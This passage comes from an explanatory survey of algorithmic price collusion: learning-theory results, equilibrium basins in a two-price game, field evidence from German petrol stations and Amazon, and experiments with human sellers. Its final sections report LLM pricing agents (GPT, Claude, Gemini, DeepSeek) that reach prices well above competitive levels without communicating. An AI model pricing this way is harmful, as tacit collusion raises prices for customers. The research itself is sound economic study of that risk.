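In the two-firm simulations, both firms earned less than their equilibrium profits while learning, whether or not prices were sticky. Total surplus (consumers' gains plus profits) stayed below its equilibrium level only when prices were very sticky. When firms could also see total output, they came within 1 percent of the equilibrium rules about six times faster and lost less profit while learning.

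Unlike Wu and Zeevi's sellers, Chu and colleagues' firms reach the equilibrium even though their exploration fades. This is probably because they discard old data after each phase, so early joint movements cannot keep distorting their estimates. The restriction to linear rules also matters, because a linear rule cannot represent a price war that starts when the price crosses a threshold.

### How the guarantees compare

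| Result | Games covered | What a player sees besides its own actions and payoffs | What converges | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and Mas-Colell, two-period rule | finite, with an equilibrium in single actions | all actions | actions | about 17 periods with two prices, roughly 50,000 with 15 |
| Foster and Young | finite, two players | nothing | strategies stay near equilibrium most of the time | proven settings far too slow for practical use |
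| Leslie and Collins | zero-sum or partnership, two players, no state | nothing | strategies, to near an equilibrium | long run |
| Arslan and Yüksel | finite and weakly acyclic | the state | policies | depends on phase length and the path to equilibrium |
| Chu and colleagues | linear-quadratic, with a stable equilibrium | the state | linear rules | error falls as t^(−1/4) at best |

All five results concern what players eventually do, and none guarantees good profits along the way. They also refer to different equilibria. Regret testers in the two-price game end near low prices, because that is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game. Arslan and Yüksel's learners condition on a state, so permanent defection and conditional cooperation both satisfy the theorem.

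## Does a convergence guarantee tell us which equilibrium is reached?

A convergence guarantee tells us which equilibrium is reached only if the game has just one. The two-price game with a discount factor of 0.95 has several when firms condition on last period's prices. Each firm earns 4 per period in one of them and 10 in others, and a proof that learners converge to an equilibrium is compatible with either result. The information in the state determines which equilibria exist, but the one the learners reach depends on their starting values, their exploration rule and how long they have to learn.

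### How the state determines which equilibria exist

Suppose a firm expects its rival to price high this period. A low price would earn it 14 instead of 10, so it prices high only if that leads to a sufficiently better future:

δ · (value of the next state after a high price − value of the next state after a low price) ≥ 4.

If both firms are stateless, today's prices have no effect on tomorrow's, so the difference in brackets is zero and both firms price low. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (2021) gives the general result that if players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cannot condition on history, the only equilibrium is to play the one-shot Nash equilibrium in every period.

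A state the firms cannot influence, such as the weather, doesn't help. A price cut today leaves tomorrow's weather unchanged, so the difference is still zero and the firms can only switch among one-shot equilibria.

When the state is last period's prices, a price cut changes it, and the firms' rules can prescribe low prices in the new state. Three rules are then equilibria if both firms follow them. The table shows how each rule values the next state when the rival has just priced high, with a discount factor of 0.95:

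| Rule | Value after a high price | Value after a low price | δ × difference | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 80 | 80 | 0 | any |
| Grim trigger: high only after both priced high | 200 | 80 | 114 | at least 0.4 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift: high after matching prices, low after differing ones | 200 | 194 | 5.7 | at least 2/3 |

The threshold for win-stay, lose-shift follows from the condition above. After matching prices, both firms price high and earn 10. After differing prices, both price low and earn 4. Their prices then match, so they return to the high price in the next period. The two states therefore differ in value by the profit lost in one period, 10 − 4 = 6. The condition becomes 6δ ≥ 4, or δ ≥ 2/3. Firms are also willing to carry out the punishment, because a firm that priced high during it would earn nothing and prolong it.

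Meylahn and Janssen (2021), in *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, find all such equilibria by mapping which rules are best responses to each other. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, state that these three are the only ones possible in a prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory. At a discount factor of 0.95, all three also solve the marginal equations of partial-information Nash Q-learning.

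### Learners that start near an equilibrium

*Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) describes a folk theorem for learning. When players remember a limited number of periods, Q-learners and learners that gradually adjust their strategies converge to strict equilibria of repeated games. An equilibrium is strict if any player who deviates from it does worse. Learning can therefore lead to many different profit levels, just as many are possible in equilibrium under the original folk theorem.

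The convergence is local, so the learners must start close enough to the equilibrium. Suppose a firm's rival follows a grim trigger but sometimes prices low by mistake after both have priced high. With a discount factor of 0.95, the firm still does best to price high after both have priced high if the rival makes this mistake less than about 35 percent of the time. Small errors in the rival's strategy therefore don't change the firm's best response, and learning can correct them. The same is true near permanent low pricing, so learners that start near either equilibrium stay near it.

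To predict the outcome, we would need to know the size of each equilibrium's basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which learners reach it. The folk theorem for learning does not determine these sizes. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* derives bounds on the basins for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which learners change their policies gradually.

### How likely is each equilibrium?

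*Can Decentralized Q-learning learn to collude?* (2024) points out that the algorithms known to collude had no convergence guarantees. Janusz Meylahn therefore studied one that has a guarantee, Arslan and Yüksel's method, in which firms hold their policies fixed while they learn. *Quantifying the likelihood of collusion by provably convergent reinforcement learning* (2024) shows that the prisoner's dilemma with one period of memory meets the condition for convergence. The same analysis identifies each equilibrium's basin of attraction, and hence the probability of reaching it.

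For the two-price game, we can work out the basins by hand. A rule specifies a high or low price after each of four price pairs, which makes 16 rules. Each has one best response, which has its own best response, and so on. With a discount factor of 0.95, these chains end as follows:

| Final rule | Starting rules that lead to it | Probability from a random start |
|---|---|---|
| Always low | 13 | 81% |
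| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2 | 12.5% |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 6% |

The probabilities hold if each firm starts with a random rule and learns its best response correctly in every phase. Eventually, one firm switches to the best response to its rival's rule while the rival keeps that rule, which puts both firms on the rival's chain. Either firm is equally likely to be the first to switch alone, so the probabilities match the shares of starting rules.

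With a discount factor of 0.5, win-stay, lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium, and 15 of the 16 rules lead to permanent low prices. Even at 0.95, the algorithm with the convergence guarantee reaches low prices about four times in five from random starting rules, but if both firms start with win-stay, lose-shift, perhaps because they learned it in a simulator, they will keep it.

A different definition of the basin gives almost the opposite impression. *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* considers a player that chooses only between a grim trigger and always defecting, and defines the basin by how likely the rival must be to use the grim trigger before it becomes the better choice. In the two-price game, this probability is 3.5 percent at a discount factor of 0.95 and 67 percent at 0.5. This measure makes the grim trigger look like the natural outcome for patient firms, but firms that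 learn by switching to best responses reach it only if at least one of them already follows it, because it is the best response only to itself. The basins must therefore be calculated for the learning rule that the firms use.

### From low prices to high ones

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, prove that Q-learning can lead from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. Their result covers self-play, in which both players use the same Q-table. Without exploration, it depends on the starting estimates. For the two-price game with a discount factor of 0.95, these conditions are sufficient:

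- In every state, the low price starts with the higher estimate, so the firms begin by always pricing low.
- After both have priced low, the estimate for the high price is between 80 and 138.
- After both have priced high, the estimate for the high price is between 138 and 200. It is also above the estimate for pricing low after both have priced low.

Suppose both firms value pricing high at 100 after a low-price period and at 150 after a high-price period. Both price low at first and earn 4 each, so their estimate for pricing low after a low-price period falls towards 80. Once it is below 100, they switch to the high price. They still price low after a high-price period, so prices alternate, and each firm's profit alternates between 10 and 4. Their estimate for pricing low after a high-price period then moves towards 138. When it drops below 150, they start pricing high in every period,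 and their estimate for pricing high after a high-price period rises to 200.

If the first of those estimates had been 79 instead of 100, the firms would have priced low for ever, even with the same game, state and learning rule.

The shared table makes the firms raise their prices together, so neither ever prices high alone and earns nothing. Without exploration, their prices never differ, so they never learn what to do after one of them undercuts. They end up with win-stay, lose-shift, which is an equilibrium because it punishes undercutting with a low price, but that low price is left over from the starting table.

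Bertrand and colleagues extend the result to learners that explore. If the exploration and learning rates are small enough, the shared-table learner has a high probability of reaching either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating rule. In simulations of 2,000 periods, no run reached cooperation when players took the action with the lower estimated value 20 percent of the time. A deep Q-network first trained against a random opponent also moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift in about 6,000 iterations of self-play. Bertrand and colleagues call self-play the major limitation of their analysis, since competing firms would normally have separate tables.

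### When firms never stop exploring

Learners with a fixed exploration rate and learning rate keep moving between equilibria, so Meylahn and Schäfer instead ask what share of the time the learners spend in each one.

The grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift both sustain high prices when nobody explores, but only win-stay, lose-shift keeps prices high most of the time when firms occasionally explore. Suppose each firm picks its price at random in 1 percent of periods. Under a grim trigger, a random low price ends the high prices after about 100 periods. To restore them, both firms must randomly price high in the same period, which takes about 40,000 periods on average. Both firms therefore price high only about 0.25 percent of the time. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the firms recover from a random low price after two periods, and both price high about 98 percent of the time.

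Learning can also cause a firm to abandon its rule. To predict how often, Meylahn and Schäfer look at the gap between the two Q-values in each state. A small gap is easier for random fluctuations to reverse, so they compare the smallest gap in each equilibrium. In the two-price game with rare exploration, the gap for always low is 4 in every state. Under win-stay, lose-shift, the smallest gap is between pricing high and pricing low after matching prices:

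10 + δV − [14 + δ(V − 6)] = 6δ − 4,

where V is the value of a state with matching prices. This is 1.7 at a discount factor of 0.95 and can never reach 4. The method therefore predicts that the firms spend more time at low prices, however patient they are.

If each firm earned 12 instead of 10 when both priced high, the smallest gap under win-stay, lose-shift would be 8δ − 2. High prices would then dominate at discount factors above 0.75. With a 10 percent exploration rate, Meylahn and Schäfer's full formula raises that threshold to 0.97.

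They tested the formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, running each from ten starting points for 200 million periods. The formula separated mostly cooperative from mostly competitive outcomes with an F1 score of 0.85 to 0.95. F1 measures classification accuracy; a perfect score is 1, and a constant prediction scores at most 0.5. The formula is a rule of thumb rather than a theorem because it ignores differences in the size of the fluctuations.

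Xu and Zhao proved that stateless learners spend almost all their time at the Nash price in the long run if exploration is rare enough, whereas learners with one period of memory can spend most of their time cooperating.

The exploration schedule can matter just as much. In den Boer and colleagues' two-price version of the standard market, where exploration faded, far more runs ended in win-stay, lose-shift than in permanent low prices. For the same profits, Meylahn and Schäfer's formula gives a discount-factor threshold of about 1.2, which is impossible to reach, so it predicts mostly low prices under constant exploration. Fading exploration may therefore preserve an equilibrium that constant exploration would upset.

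Random fluctuations can also favour cooperation. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* cites a 2023 study by Barfuss and Meylahn of learners that update after batches of experience. Cooperative outcomes were about twice as frequent with finite batches as in the limit without fluctuations. Arslan and Yüksel's convergence proof requires long learning phases, which reduce such fluctuations, so the conditions that make convergence provable may also make cooperation less likely.

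### When better-off firms explore less

A learning rule can favour some equilibria by design. In the method of Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, each firm has a belief about its rival's policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Learning then repeats these steps:

1. The firm plays a slightly randomised best response to its belief for a long block of periods.
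2. At the end of some blocks, it tests the belief against what it observed. If the test rejects the belief, the firm draws a new one at random.
3. If the belief passes, the firm still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V). Here V is the profit the firm expects over time, f is an increasing function with positive values, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1.

Because ξ is less than 1, a firm that expects higher profits explores less. Suppose ξ is 0.01 and f is average profit per period divided by 4. In the two-price game, a firm that earns 4 draws a new belief after one in 100 successful tests, and a firm that earns 10 does so after one in 100,000. High-price equilibria therefore last about 1,000 times as long. Even if the random search found the low-price equilibrium 99 times as often, the firms would spend about 91 percent of their time in equilibrium at high prices. With ξ at 0.001, the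 share would be 99.7 percent.

When firms earn different profits, the one with the lowest profit explores most and is most likely to upset the equilibrium. Wang and Wu prove that, as ξ approaches zero, firms with the same f spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that give the worst-off firm as much as possible. If one firm's f makes it explore more readily than the others at similar profits, the selection can shift towards equilibria that favour it.

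Yang and Wu (2025) had proved the same selection result for one-shot games in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*. The rule would lead to low prices in the one-shot two-price game, because both firms pricing low is the only equilibrium, but it leads to high prices if the firms condition on past prices.

Wang and Wu apply their theorem to firms that choose outputs and observe a noisy public signal of every firm's output. They call collusion "inevitable" if the firms are patient, remember enough periods, receive accurate enough signals and use suitable learning settings. Under these conditions, in every outcome that survives in the long run, every firm earns more than the lowest profit any firm earns in the one-shot equilibrium. If the firms are identical, their profits can come arbitrarily close to the highest possible with equal outputs.

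The proof constructs one collusive equilibrium and shows that the selected outcome must be about as good or better for the worst-off firm. In the linear output market from an earlier section, with demand fixed at 300, each firm earns 10,000 in the one-shot equilibrium and 11,250 if both produce 75. A firm can gain at most about 1,400 by deviating for one period, and it loses 1,250 in each period of punishment at the one-shot outputs. Two periods of punishment are therefore enough to deter this if the firms are patient and the signals accurate, and they need to remember only two periods.

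In ε-greedy Q-learning, by contrast, the exploration rate does not depend on profit, so firms do not explore less in a profitable equilibrium. Wang and Wu's firms must also know how actions affect their own profits and the state, which a Q-learner does not need to know. Wang and Wu's firms must coordinate their blocks and, if the game is repeated, restart the game many times to collect data.

The general theorem can cover a firm that observes only the state and its own profit, if the firm can infer enough about its rival's policy from its profits. In the two-price game it can, because each of the four possible profits corresponds to one price pair. The collusion result instead assumes that firms observe the public signal of outputs.

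Wang and Wu also prove that a longer memory never lowers the worst-off firm's expected profit in the selected outcome, because firms can ignore the extra information. But profits fell when Calvano and colleagues gave Q-learners a memory of three past market prices instead of one. The theorem describes the long run and doesn't account for the time firms need to learn with a larger state. In the two-price game, even if beliefs move only in steps of ten percentage points, each firm has about 161,000 possible beliefs with one period of memory and about 7 × 10²¹ with two. Searching the larger set at random could take longer than any market lasts.

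### What an average price can hide

Even with identical settings, chance during early exploration can lead to very different outcomes. Siegieda, in *Convergence to multiple price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, repeated Klein's simulations of two sellers that take turns setting one of seven prices. The monopoly price is 1/2. Besides the original setting, in which each seller remembers its rival's last price, Siegieda gave one seller either no memory or a memory of two periods. Each setting had 1,000 runs, which Siegieda sorted into groups by their final prices:

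| Final outcome | Both remember one period | One period against none | One period against two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1/6 | – | 74.2% | – |
| Price of 1/3 | 42.0% | 16.4% | 40.6% |
| Price of 1/2 (monopoly) | 25.2% | 8.4% | 51.2% |
| Price of 2/3 | 3.3% | 1.0% | 3.2% |
| Price cycles | 29.5% | – | 5.0% |

In the original setting, profit averaged 0.109 per seller per period across all runs. It was 0.125 in runs that reached the monopoly price, about 0.11 in those that settled on another fixed price, and 0.094 in those that cycled. Most runs did not reach the monopoly price, and almost a third never settled on a fixed price.

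Siegieda concludes that differences in memory stabilise collusion. Prices were more stable when one seller had no memory, but they were also lower. The table implies an average price of about 0.23, compared with 0.42 when both sellers remembered one period. This contradicts Siegieda's statement that prices were higher with the memoryless seller.

The most common price in that setting, 1/6, is also a one-shot equilibrium. Each seller earns 0.069 by matching it and could undercut it only by charging zero. The remaining 26 percent of runs cannot have ended in equilibrium if the final policies stay fixed. For example, each seller earns 0.111 at a price of 1/3, but the seller with memory could earn 0.139 by permanently charging 1/6, because its rival cannot respond.

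Siegieda's equilibrium check compares the price a seller charges with the best price according to that seller's own Q-values, so it cannot detect errors in those values. Klein's stricter check is better evidence for the original setting, and about two-thirds of runs passed it.

### What would a guarantee need to predict prices?

To predict prices, a convergence guarantee would have to give the probability of reaching each equilibrium and the starting values, exploration rule and memory for which that probability holds. Researchers usually try to prove convergence from as many starting points as possible, so their theorems give little information about how the starting point affects the outcome.

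It would also need a time horizon. Starting values stop mattering only if learners have time to move between equilibria often. In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, the behavior of some learners with low exploration and learning rates still depended on their starting values after 200 million periods. For those learners, the long-run shares of time in each equilibrium would be a poor forecast even at that horizon.

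den Boer and colleagues argue that Q-learning reaches collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's objective. With a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 100 periods make up only 0.6 percent of the total value of a constant stream of profits, while learning typically takes hundreds of thousands of periods. A firm that really discounted its profits at this rate would have little reason to wait for a collusive equilibrium. If price changes are frequent, however, the firm's true discount factor per period is much closer to 1, and the later profits matter more.

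## Do pricing systems and AI agents in use behave like these learners?

Vendors keep the details of their pricing software secret, but the available evidence suggests that most of it differs from a Q-learner that observes only its own profit. Many programs follow fixed rules, and those that learn often use rivals' prices as inputs.

### What pricing software does and what it sees

*Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) surveys 185 repricing tools from 130 companies. These tools change a seller's prices automatically, typically within minutes, and some cost only a few dozen euros a month. The survey relies on vendors' claims and leaves out software that firms build for themselves.

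Fixed-rule pricing tools, which follow rules the seller writes, can produce high prices without learning anything. In one called Prisync, a seller can choose to stay 5 euros above its cheapest competitor, provided the price is at least 5 euros above cost. If two sellers used this rule against each other, each update would raise their prices by 5 euros until one of them reached a maximum.

*Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) cites the survey's finding that 27 percent of these tools are claimed to be self-learning. Calzolari and Hanspach explain that such tools differ in whether they take future profits into account, how much they experiment, and how much knowledge their designers build in. Some assume from the start that demand falls as price rises, which greatly reduced collusion in Asker and colleagues' simulations.

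Some large companies use reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. Werner cites a pricing system at the Chinese retailer Alibaba that uses a form of Q-learning, and a discount system at a Chinese budget hotel group. Zalando, Zara, Asos and Walmart combine machine learning with numerical optimisation, an approach that is probably closer to the demand-fitting methods described earlier. Bichler and colleagues see little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in pricing.

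Sellers' information about rivals varies by market. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that vendors of pricing software say it uses inputs such as costs, sales, market conditions and competitors' prices. Bichler and colleagues' model of a seller that learns only from its own profit fits large online platforms better, because a product there can have many substitutes.

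### How long would live learning take?

Bichler and colleagues cite a report that the average price on Amazon changed every ten minutes in 2018. At that rate, a firm sets 52,560 prices a year. The table converts learning times from the simulations into calendar time:

| Learners | Periods | One price every ten minutes | One price a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers that fit a demand line (Baek and colleagues) | 500 | 3.5 days | 1.4 years |
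| Soft actor-critic (Frick) | 50,000 | about 1 year | 137 years |
| Q-learners, faster runs (Calvano and colleagues) | 400,000 | 7.6 years | about 1,100 years |
| Q-learners, until exploration falls to 1 percent (Werner) | 460 million | about 8,800 years | over a million years |

The last row follows from Werner's preferred exploration schedule for two firms, which sets β to about 10⁻⁸ in the same formula that Calvano and colleagues use. Even ten minutes may be too short for a firm to tell whether a price worked, unless it sells many units in that time.

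Firms that use Q-learning would therefore have to train it beforehand. Each of Werner's simulations takes only seconds. Calzolari and Hanspach note that vendors often train self-learning tools partly in simulated markets, because experimenting on real customers can be expensive. According to Clark and Ershov, vendors typically train their programs on historical data first, then update them with live sales.

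As described earlier, policies that are trained beforehand and then frozen lose most of their collusive profit when paired with a partner they did not train with. Werner's results suggest how firms could avoid this loss. Werner ranked trained algorithms by their profit over all states, with a penalty based on how often they failed to play a best response. In a two-firm market with six prices, the 100 best algorithms had all learned the same version of win-stay, lose-shift. Firms that trained separately and selected their algorithms this way could therefore end up with matching rules and collude from the start. In larger markets, two firms would be less likely to arrive at the same rule.

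### German petrol stations

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report price changes in real time, and apps and websites show them to drivers, so rivals' prices are easy to observe. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in a study also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, found that adopting it raised margins only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software.

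The researchers had no list of adopters, so they looked for abrupt changes in how stations set prices. Clark and Ershov, who worked on the study, say it used four measures, including the number of price changes per day and how quickly a station responded to competitors. A station counted as an adopter if at least two measures shifted within four weeks. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

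Stations that adopt software may also have better managers or face different local conditions. To separate the software's effect from these differences, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. They reasoned that a brand's headquarters may help its stations with the cost of new technology, whatever the conditions at any one station. With this method, adoption raised margins by about 15 percent on average. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent where all adopted, relative to markets where none did. The method would overstate the software's effect if brands that promoted it also raised margins through other changes to their pricing policy.

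The size of the estimate depends on how the researchers identify adopters. In a draft with three measures of adoption, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) classified about 30 percent of stations as adopters and estimated a 9 percent average increase in margins. In two-station markets, margins were about 38 percent higher when both stations adopted. In an older working paper, Assad estimated this increase at 28 percent. In all versions, adoption by only one of the two stations had no effect on the market's margin.

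The 2021 draft also reports that margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Assad and colleagues take this delay as a sign that the algorithms were learning to collude. But a tabular Q-learner would have to change its price every 79 seconds to complete 400,000 periods in a year, while Harrington (2024) says petrol prices often change several times a day. If the delay reflects learning, the software must have used a much faster learning method or been extensively trained beforehand.

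When both stations had adopted pricing programs, each became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. Their responses to price rises did not change. This pattern is consistent with tacit collusion, but also with a fixed rule that matches any price cut. The researchers could not observe which program a station used or which inputs the program relied on. According to Harrington, one developer, a2i Systems, supplied many German stations. Two competing stations may therefore have used the same program, and higher margins could reflect the developer's design rather than anything two separate learners discovered.

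### Amazon sellers

Repricing software initially lowered prices on Amazon. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* compares prices before and after sellers began using it. Those sellers cut their prices by about 17 percent, and market prices fell by about 10 percent.

Pricing companies then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price in the hope that competitors will follow. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both the competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4 percent. Prices then moved in cycles of undercutting and recovery. In Musolff's model of these markets, the average price over a cycle is the monopoly price. Such cycles were still rare in the data, but the model implies they could become much more common.

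Klein's learners found similar cycles by trial and error, whereas pricing companies designed the resetting strategies. Musolff's results therefore show that simple software can raise real prices, but we cannot infer from them what independent learners would do or how much each competitor's software could observe.

### What happens when people set some of the prices?

Werner compares people and Q-learners in the same market using laboratory experiments. Sixty simulated customers each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if its price is at most 4. Sellers choose whole-number prices from 0 to 5, have no costs, and see all prices after each round. Each game has a 95 percent chance of continuing after each round, which corresponds to a discount factor of 0.95. The competitive benchmark is a price of 1.

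In the mixed markets, people faced a frozen algorithm that Werner had selected with the ranking described above. It charges 4 if every seller charged 4 in the last round or every seller charged 1, and otherwise it nearly always charges 1. Average market prices were:

| Number of sellers | People only | One algorithm | Two algorithms | Three algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.48 | 2.61 | 3.97 | – |
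| Three | 1.86 | 1.32 | 2.48 | 2.26 |

With two sellers, replacing one person with an algorithm made no statistically significant difference, while replacing both raised the price almost to the monopoly level. The German petrol data show the same pattern. With three sellers, a single algorithm seems to have made the market more competitive, probably because the algorithm returns to the high price only after all three sellers have charged 1 in the same round, which the two people may not manage to coordinate.

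People also learned to collude. In markets with three human sellers, the average price rose from 1.57 in the first game to 2.40 in the third. By then it no longer differed significantly from the price three algorithms reached.

Managers must also be willing to use such an algorithm. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) had 300 participants play five games in the same two-seller market. One group set prices without help, another could let an algorithm set prices for a whole game, and a third could receive the same algorithm's recommendations and override them. Of those with access to it, between 45 and 86 percent used the algorithm, depending on the group and the game.

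In the first game, handing over control raised the average price from 2.52 to 3.16. By the fifth, the average was higher without an algorithm (3.12) than when participants could delegate (2.72) or override recommendations (2.22). Whenever both sellers delegated, the price stayed at 4, but after the first game both did so in only about a quarter of the markets where delegation was possible.

Many participants undercut the algorithm even though doing so earned them less. A seller that keeps charging 4 alongside it earns 120 per round. A seller that undercuts to 3 earns 180 once, but then at most 30 while the algorithm charges 1. Repeating this cycle is worth about 107 per round at a discount factor of 0.95. Participants who received recommendations also seldom got back to the high price after a round of low prices. These results suggest that simulations of two algorithms overstate the effect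 on prices where managers can refuse the software or overrule it.

The effect also depends on the strategy the software recommends. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* describes an experiment with three human sellers who received non-binding advice. Recommending mild punishment for undercutting led to lower prices, while a subgame perfect equilibrium strategy produced a wider range of outcomes, some of them more collusive.

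### Would a firm want its algorithm to learn quickly?

A firm that delegates pricing also chooses the algorithm's settings. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, October 2026) models how two firms would choose their algorithms' learning speeds. Each algorithm charges a high price with some probability, which it steadily adjusts in whichever direction raises current profit. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both algorithms always end up charging the low price, but the firms care about the profits they earn before then.

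Learning faster lets a firm undercut sooner, but depending on the payoffs, it can also make the rival's algorithm cut its price faster. In the two-price game of earlier sections, a firm earns 4 more by pricing low, whether its rival prices high or low. The rival's algorithm therefore cuts its price at the same speed whatever the firm does, so the firm always benefits from learning faster.

The theory gives a different answer if undercutting a high-priced rival gains less than matching a low-priced one. In Askenazi-Golan and colleagues' example, these gains are 1 and 2. As one firm's price falls, the other's algorithm gains more from pricing low and adjusts faster, which shortens the profitable period for both. Against a rival with a learning speed of 1, a firm that starts with a 90 percent chance of pricing high does best with a speed of about 0.91. For some payoffs of this kind, both firms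 choose a moderate learning speed in equilibrium.

High prices can therefore last a long time even when theory guarantees that they will eventually become competitive. The model leaves out noise and random exploration, and it always gives each algorithm the direction of price change that would raise its profit. A Q-learner has to find that direction by trying prices, which takes even longer.

### Language models as pricing agents

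Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, avoid the long training that Q-learning needs. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, cite reports that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use generative AI in pricing. In their experiments, which they updated in August 2026, they put LLM agents in the standard test market.

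Each agent received plain-language instructions to maximise its firm's long-run profit. After every period it saw all prices and the demand for its own product. It did not know the demand formula or that its competitor was a computer, and the agents could not communicate. Pairs of agents quickly reached prices well above the one-shot Nash level. The result also held with noise, unequal demand, different kinds of pricing agents in the same market, and the newer model GPT-5.2.

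Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected prices. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to high prices, but the first led to higher ones, with profits close to the monopoly level. Neither version mentioned collusion or retaliation.

Agents with the first wording also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected their prices, Fish and colleagues rewound a simulation and replaced an agent's written reasoning with a passage from another session that recommended avoiding a price war. The agent then charged substantially more than it had without the change. This is good evidence that concern about price wars helps keep prices high.

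Fish and colleagues also found that agents tended to follow a competitor's low price with low prices of their own for several periods. They observed this pattern in prices that the agents chose in normal play. Showing that these responses make undercutting unprofitable would require testing the best possible deviation, as with the Q-learners.

### Markets with different language models

Agents may not behave alike if competing firms buy them from different providers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the standard market to four firms, which lowers the Nash price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. The agents used one of the cheapest models from each of four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Lee set their reasoning to the lowest available level and used a shortened form of the wording that had led to higher prices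 in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

Each agent saw all four prices from the last 20 periods, along with its own sales, its own profit and short notes it had written to itself. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 periods. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods for some of the markets:

| Market | Price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude agents | 1.91 | 0.79 |
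| Four Gemini agents | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| Four DeepSeek agents | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| Four GPT agents | 2.62 | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini and two Claude agents | 2.08 | 0.92 |
| One agent of each kind | 1.41 | 0.02 |

The GPT agents had the highest prices and the lowest profits. In 14 of 20 runs, their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, so far above the monopoly level that most customers bought nothing. In four of the Gemini runs, prices stayed at the starting price of 3.00, and each firm earned less than half the Nash profit. These prices harm customers more than successful collusion would, but they would look competitive if judged only by a profit index.

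Using different models did not reliably prevent high prices. The average profit index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lee's paper describes the market with one agent of each kind as significantly less collusive than the average single-model market, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for testing seven kinds of mixed market.

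In mixed markets, Gemini agents kept the price high. They started and settled at the highest prices, while their partners charged a few cents less and took more of the customers. DeepSeek agents earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

### How these agents differ from Q-learners

An LLM agent chooses its first price without any experience of the market. In Lee's study, Gemini agents started at 3.00 and Claude agents at 2.50 in all 220 cases for each model. Firms that use the same model can therefore start at the same high price before observing anything about each other. Two Q-learners that explore at random match prices at first only by chance.

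The agents also settle much sooner than Q-learners. Most runs that reached a stable price in Lee's study did so within about 30 periods, which is five hours at one price every ten minutes. The agents adapted through the price history and their notes while their underlying models stayed fixed, so the convergence theorems for Q-learning do not apply to them.

The agents experimented very little once prices had settled. After the first 30 periods, Gemini agents changed their price in 8 percent of periods and Claude agents in 3 percent. They also rarely retaliated. When a competitor newly undercut them by at least a cent, Gemini agents cut their price in the next period 22 percent of the time, and Claude agents 18 percent. If three rivals responded independently at these rates, about half of undercuts would bring no price cut in the next period.

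If three firms in these markets charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 as long as the others do not react. Lee did not test how they would react to such a large cut. But the low rate of retaliation suggests that prices stay high mainly because the agents stop trying other prices, as many Q-learners do, and less because they punish undercutting.

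The agents in both studies could see every competitor's price. Agents that saw only their own profit would presumably start at the same prices, because no agent has any history in the first period. After that, like firms that see only a noisy market signal, they could not be sure why their sales fell. An agent might keep its price high to avoid a price war it could not see, or cut its price after any bad period.

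## Would hiding rivals' prices, or other rules, keep prices competitive?

Hiding rivals' prices would stop pricing algorithms from retaliating against price cuts they observe, but it would leave most other causes of high prices in place. Some remedies for those causes also depend on the information it would hide.

### Making some algorithms unlawful

Harrington (2018), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, proposes prohibiting pricing algorithms with certain properties, whether or not the firms using them communicated. Courts usually look for communication because they cannot observe a manager's strategy, and firms may raise prices together because their costs have risen. If courts convicted firms on prices alone, competing firms might delay price cuts to avoid looking coordinated. Investigators can, however, read a pricing algorithm's code, or feed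 it invented market conditions and record the prices it sets.

Harrington would choose the prohibited properties by comparing how often collusive and competitive algorithms have them. If 60 percent of collusive algorithms and 5 percent of competitive ones had a property, banning it would catch many colluders and few others. Researchers would find such properties by letting algorithms compete in simulated markets and looking for what distinguishes the high-priced outcomes. They would then rerun the simulations with those properties forbidden. One candidate is exact price matching, which Harrington finds in many past cartels but in no theory of competition.

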